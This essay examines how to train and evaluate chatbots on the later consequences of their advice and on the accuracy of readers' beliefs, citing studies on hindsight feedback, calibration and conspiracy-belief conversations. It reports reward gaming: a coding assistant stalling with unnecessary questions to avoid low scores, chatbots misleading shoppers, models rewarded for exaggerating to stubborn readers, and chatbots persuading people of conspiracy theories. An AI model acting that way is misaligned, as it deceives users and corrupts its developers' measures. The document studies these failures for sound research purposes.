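Liang and colleagues also report a failure by a chatbot trained with partial hindsight. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the shop had two, at $770 and $950. The chatbot claimed that only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust. The utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but the customer had no reason to complain because they could not tell that they had missed a better deal.

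The researchers also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the customer full information about the outcome, something real shoppers rarely get. Businesses have a similar problem with lost sales. When a shop runs out of stock, its sales records leave out the customers who would have bought something (*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, 2026).

Ratings from real chatbot users show how much depends on whether people recognize the harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to examine over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. In some of them, there were signs that the harm had already happened:

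- Where users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, ratings were well below average. Many of these users expressed regret.
- Where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average. Some had ended relationships or lost money because of those beliefs, but most still held them.

The low ratings in the first group are partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs the classifier used. The second group is more worrying for hindsight training, because these users had already experienced some of the consequences and still approved of the advice. Asking them later would not necessarily have changed their ratings.

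A developer could score the user's outcome instead of asking for a rating. This is easy in the simulated shop, because the customer states their needs and the prices are known. Outside the simulation, the developer again has to decide what counts as an error.

### Distant outcomes, bad luck and blame

Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by looking only N steps ahead. The error in comparing two chatbots' total utility is at most

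γᴺ⁺¹ × (best possible r − worst possible r) / (1 − γ)

If each step is a month and γ is 0.95, a rating after one year could miss up to 51% of the largest possible difference between the chatbots, and a rating after five years could miss up to about 4%. A reliable rating of advice to a café might therefore arrive long after the company had replaced the model that gave the advice. A simulator can produce five years of results immediately, but its errors may accumulate over the simulated years.

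Late results are also harder to trace to their causes. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* gives the example of a customer who orders less several weeks after a supplier fails to deliver in full. By then, the supplier has made many other decisions that could explain the drop.

Ordinary luck matters less because it averages out over many conversations, but the way people explain their luck may not average out. In an invented example, a café has a 40% chance of surviving. Survival is worth 1 to the owner, failure −1, and not opening 0. Encouraging the owner to open has an expected utility of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a warning that stops them should score higher. But if owners blame half of all failures on bad luck and rate the advice a neutral 0 in those cases, encouragement gets an average rating of 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, and training rewards it again.

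*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that a known outcome was predictable all along, can have the opposite effect. Suppose a café has a 70% chance of surviving, and survival counts as +1 and failure as −1. Encouragement is then good advice, with an expected utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. But owners whose cafés fail may feel that the chatbot should have predicted the failure. If their anger makes each failure count three times as much, the average rating for encouragement is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the chatbot learns to discourage sound plans. Scoring the outcome itself, rather than using the owner's rating, avoids both distortions.

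### Delayed feedback in products

Since withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI has described a move toward judging advice by its later results. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". OpenAI still tracks return visits, but these don't show whether the advice worked, and it did not explain how it would find out.

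Developers can get feedback sooner from a user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets something else and complains. Developers show the model this complaint and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original reply. They then train it to avoid the words that have become less likely. This can teach a model to follow instructions, but a customer who believes a false claim about a television has no reason to complain until the television arrives. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) therefore proposes collecting users' judgements over a longer period.

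The outcome of programming help is known sooner than that of most advice. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its model on data from real use and checks whether the assistant's changes stay in the user's code. In a live comparison, the retrained model's changes stayed 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the model also learned to avoid bad scores by asking unnecessary questions to put off editing code. A shopping chatbot could do something similar by talking customers out of every purchase, since buying nothing scores 0 and a mistake scores −1. To discourage this, the developer could subtract the value of the best available product from each customer's utility, so that missing a suitable product would also lower the chatbot's score. Cursor's measure can also miss faulty code, which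 can remain in a program for as long as nobody notices the fault.

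## Scoring a model on its reader's forecasts

Hindsight scoring judges advice by how things turn out for the user, so it misses false beliefs that the user never acts on or whose cost they never notice. When a question has a known answer, a developer can score the belief itself. The method comes from Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. A model writes a passage, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model earns

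reward = log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

In an example from Band and colleagues, a model writes a clinical note, and a doctor who reads it then estimates which condition the patient has. They score the reader's forecast with the logarithmic scoring rule, which is proper. Developers usually apply such rules to a model's own forecasts.

### Why leaving the reader miscalibrated loses reward

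Suppose a café has a 60% chance of surviving, and its owner makes a forecast after reading a chatbot's assessment. If the owner forecasts a 90% chance of survival, the chatbot's expected reward is 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.98. The table shows other cases.

| Owner's forecast after reading | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 90% | −0.98 |
| 75% | −0.73 |
| 60% | −0.67 |
| 30% | −0.87 |

In general, if the true probability is q and the reader's forecast is p, the expected reward falls short of its maximum by

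q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This shortfall is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Preserving the owner's overconfidence therefore lowers the model's average reward by 0.31, and frightening the owner into a 30% forecast lowers it by 0.19. Unlike the mixed score in the earlier café example, this reward contains no rating, so the model has no incentive to stop partway.

A quiz question has a fixed answer, so a model that reliably gets it right maximizes its reward by making the reader certain of that answer. If the model is right only about 60% of the time on similar questions, its average reward is highest when it leaves readers 60% confident. Hedging every answer would lower the reward. If the model could have left readers 90% confident and been right 90% of the time, leaving them at 50% lowers the average reward from −0.33 to −0.69.

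### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B and TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. Another language model turned each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Training then had two stages.

The first stage taught the model to express doubt. For each request, the original model wrote eight paragraphs, and Claude 2 combined them into one, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often. For example, if nearly all the paragraphs named the same band as the answer, the summary might give that band a 90% chance of being correct. The researchers then trained the model to write such summaries directly.

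The second stage used reinforcement learning with the reader's forecast as the reward. People could not read every draft, so two small models simulated the reader. One listed the answers a paragraph offered, and the other gave each a probability. Both had learned from Claude's forecasts. Training also penalized probabilities that didn't sum to one and paragraphs that strayed too far from the first-stage model's style.

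They then tested the result on people, who read paragraphs about 1,008 questions.

| Model | Readers' accuracy | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Calibration error is the average gap between readers' confidence and their accuracy. Readers of the model trained for accuracy were almost certain of every answer, so their calibration error nearly equaled the share they got wrong. Most of the improvement came from the first stage, before readers' forecasts influenced training. The second stage's further improvement among human readers could be due to chance, although a test with simulated readers and over 11,000 questions found a similar drop in calibration error, from 0.166 to 0.108.

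Band and colleagues told human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment didn't test readers with a stable error. It shows that a model can convey its uncertainty to a reader with no opinion, but not that it can change the mind of a reader who is wrong. The reward formula would also work for readers with prior beliefs, but the model wasn't trained with any.

Later methods use different parts of this idea. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained models according to whether a simulated listener accepted their right and wrong answers, which also made the models decline to answer more often. People understand words such as "probably" differently, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represented each phrase as a range of probabilities and rewrote answers accordingly. A model rewarded only for its own forecasts,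 as in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, could be well calibrated and still leave its users mistaken.

### Why the model's text is a poor guide to the reader's belief

Checking whether a reply contains a correction would be easier than asking its reader for a forecast, but *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) shows why this check can mislead. The study gave seven models 2,685 false statements in five languages. In some prompts, the user asked whether a statement was true. In others, a student asking for search terms for an exam topic, or a professor asking for academic papers, mentioned the false statement in passing.

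The models challenged the statement in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. But 29.4% of these replies mixed criticism with praise or agreement, and they usually started with the agreement. Replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three challenged the statement.

The researchers then showed such replies to 300 English, German or Chinese speakers. Participants rated each statement's accuracy, read a reply, listed search terms they would use, and rated the statement again. Among English and German speakers, only replies that explicitly rejected the statement, without praise or agreement, reliably lowered the ratings. Even after those replies, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect criticism, the figure was about 29% in both groups.

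Chinese speakers responded differently. Only replies that agreed first and then criticized indirectly changed their ratings significantly. This may be a fluke, since there were on average 25 people for each language and type of reply, but it is a reason not to assume that one style of correction works for everyone.

A test that counted corrections in the text would give full marks to many replies that left readers believing the false statement. Starting a reply with "Wait a minute" made models challenge false statements more often, though it sometimes made them challenge true ones too. The researchers measured this change in the models' replies, so it is unclear how much the phrase would help readers.

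### How to test whether a system corrects people

A direct evaluation would measure the belief itself, in five steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers, including some that people usually get right, so that an assistant can't score well by contradicting everybody.
2. Ask each person for an answer and their confidence in it.
3. Randomly assign people to the assistant being tested or to a control conversation about something else.
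4. Ask again immediately afterwards, and once more some weeks later, without the assistant.
5. Score every answer with a proper scoring rule, and compare the two groups' improvement.

Researchers need the control group because beliefs can change without any correction. If they select people for their strong belief in something, some will have been unusually confident at the time and will give a lower rating later.

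In an invented example, everyone starts 80% confident in a false claim. People who use the assistant drop to 40% right after the conversation and rise to 60% six weeks later, while the control group is at 78% and then 76% at the same times. The Brier loss for a false claim is the square of the confidence. Right after the conversation, the assistant's users have a loss of 0.16 and the control group 0.61, an advantage of 0.45. Six weeks later, the losses are 0.36 and 0.58, so about half the advantage is gone. A developer who tested people only at the end of the session would overestimate the lasting benefit by a factor of about two.

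People who drop out should count as unchanged, since a user who leaves in annoyance has probably not been corrected.

Recent benchmarks and studies each cover part of this design. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) contains 390 cases in which a user's request rests on a false belief. In one example, a programmer asks an AI agent to reinstall a package that seems to be missing, but the package is installed and the program is running in the wrong environment. A language model judges whether the agent identifies the false belief and solves the real problem. The benchmark doesn't measure what users believe afterwards. An agent could quietly switch environments and score well on the solution, and the programmer would make the same mistake next week.

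*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) asked people for their beliefs before and after an AI's answer. In 21.0% of cases they switched to the AI's side, and in 28.7% they became more confident in a view the AI had confirmed. These figures measure movement towards the AI's view, which is an improvement only when the AI is right. *Pushback in a Haystack* used statements known to be false but had no follow-up weeks later.

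### Conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the closest match to the full design. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence point by point, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the experiments covered 2,190 believers and reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims as true and none as false.

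The researchers later looked for the cause by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale after the usual conversation, but by only 3.8 when the chatbot had to persuade people without facts or arguments. Shorter replies, or presenting the exchange as a debate, made no detectable difference. In a second experiment with a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 in the control group. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on having a conversation.

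These effects are large for a short chat, but the corrections are partial. In the second experiment, average belief fell from about 80 to 66, and only 23% of the people who had leaned towards believing their theory ended up leaning against it.

The same method can spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a chatbot argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger, so an approval score would have favoured the chatbot that misled them.

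An evaluation therefore has to score beliefs against the truth, because a measure of how far people moved would have rated the two chatbots about equally. A typical participant started at about 55. If their theory was false, their Brier loss would fall from 0.30 to 0.18 after the arguments against it and rise from 0.30 to 0.47 after the arguments for it.

A second conversation that corrected the chatbot's false claims reversed the harm, lowering belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. One safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate arguments, cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the chatbot about as good at reducing belief. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and often argued against them, but three other leading models of the time, from Anthropic, Google and xAI, usually complied.

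### What if nobody agrees on the answer?

Scoring a reader's forecast requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for matters of opinion such as whether a four-day working week is a good idea. A developer could still score readers on related factual questions, such as what happened to output at companies that tried it. If the developer used majority opinion as the answer key for matters of opinion, the model would learn to talk readers into majority opinions.

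Even factual answer keys contain mistakes. Costello and colleagues had a fact-checking model assess the conspiracy theories participants named. It classed 91% as false, 2% as true, and the rest as somewhere in between. A developer who marked every conspiracy theory as false would train a model to talk people out of the true ones, and these experiments suggest that the model could do this well.

### Readers who resist and models that exaggerate

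A reader may also refuse to believe a true statement. If the café owner stays at 90% whatever the chatbot writes, every reply gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the conversation. If contradiction makes the owner more confident, the model gets a higher reward for not contradicting them. Few people seem to be this hard to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell even among the people most convinced of their theory, though they had all agreed to take part in a study and stayed to the end of the chat.

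Partial resistance is a bigger problem. Suppose the owner moves only halfway from 90% towards the number the chatbot states. An honest "60%" leaves the owner at 75%, for an expected reward of −0.73. A false "30%" leaves the owner at 60%, for −0.67. The objective rewards the lie because it scores only the reader's belief, not how the model produced it.

Band and colleagues mostly avoided this by telling human readers to take the text literally. With a literal reader, the model scores best by giving the honest number. A more realistic reader would make training more relevant to actual users, but would also increase the model's incentive to exaggerate.

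A developer could add a separate penalty for false statements. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this would make a model only slightly worse at correcting errors, since the instruction to be accurate hardly weakened the chatbot's corrections. The penalty would not stop a model from misleading people with true statements, as the chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories sometimes did. Asking readers several related questions that the model can't foresee would help, because a misleading passage that corrects one belief is likely to make others less accurate. For example, the owner who heard "30%" might wrongly conclude that the location is hopeless.

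### Do simulated readers make the right mistakes?

The simulated reader largely determines what the model learns. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the reader's realism matters. People used a list of features to decide whether a short text came from a person or an AI. The researchers collected 21,263 such decisions, fitted a simulated reader to them, and trained a model to write lists that would lead this reader to the right answer. The reward was again based on a logarithm, here of the predicted probability that a person would decide correctly.

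For comparison, they repeated the process with a simulated reader fitted to a language model's decisions. They then tested both versions, along with others, on 693 new people.

| How the researchers trained the lists | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reader fitted to human decisions | 63.7% |
| Reader fitted to a language model's decisions | 55.1% |
| Lists that an AI judge preferred | 51.0% |

The language model that stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time, while real people with the original lists were right 51.3%, little better than guessing. Shu and colleagues suggest that the language model could already spot AI text. If a simulated reader doesn't make people's mistakes, researchers can't use it to learn which explanations would correct them.

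Their solution took four months of data collection for a single task. People also had the list in front of them when they decided, so the study doesn't show whether they learned to spot AI text without it. Another option is to build known biases into the reader. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to imitate several theories of how people change their minds, including motivated updating, in which people's wishes affect what they conclude. This requires less data, but it works only if the theories match the people who will use the chatbot.

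### Does a user have a right not to be corrected?

A person may not want a chatbot to try to change their beliefs, even if the chatbot is right. The café owner asked for menu ideas, not to have their mind changed about the café. A system rewarded for every belief it improves has an incentive to raise subjects the user never mentioned and to keep arguing a point after the user has rejected it.

Being open about the aim would address part of this objection, and it may make the AI only slightly less persuasive. In one version of the conspiracy conversations, Costello and colleagues told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the usual version, and the difference could be due to chance. The experiment could have failed to detect a loss of up to half the effect, but the AI evidently didn't need to hide its aim to change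 people's minds.

Telling users is still not the same as getting their agreement. A developer could score only beliefs that bear on what the user asked, and let users turn corrections off. The odds that the business will survive are relevant when its owner asks whether to sign a five-year lease, but not when the owner asks for a dessert recipe. Leaving them out of the answer about the lease would be a poor way to respect the owner's freedom.

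The developer could also ask the reader "What odds did the chatbot give, and why?" instead of "How likely is your café to survive?" An owner who can answer the new question correctly has understood the warning and can accept or reject it. Scoring this answer would remove the reward for wearing people down, and most of the reward for exaggerating to stubborn ones. But it would give full marks to a chatbot whose users understand every correction and believe none of them, so the developer would still need to measure users' beliefs to find out whether they still made the error.
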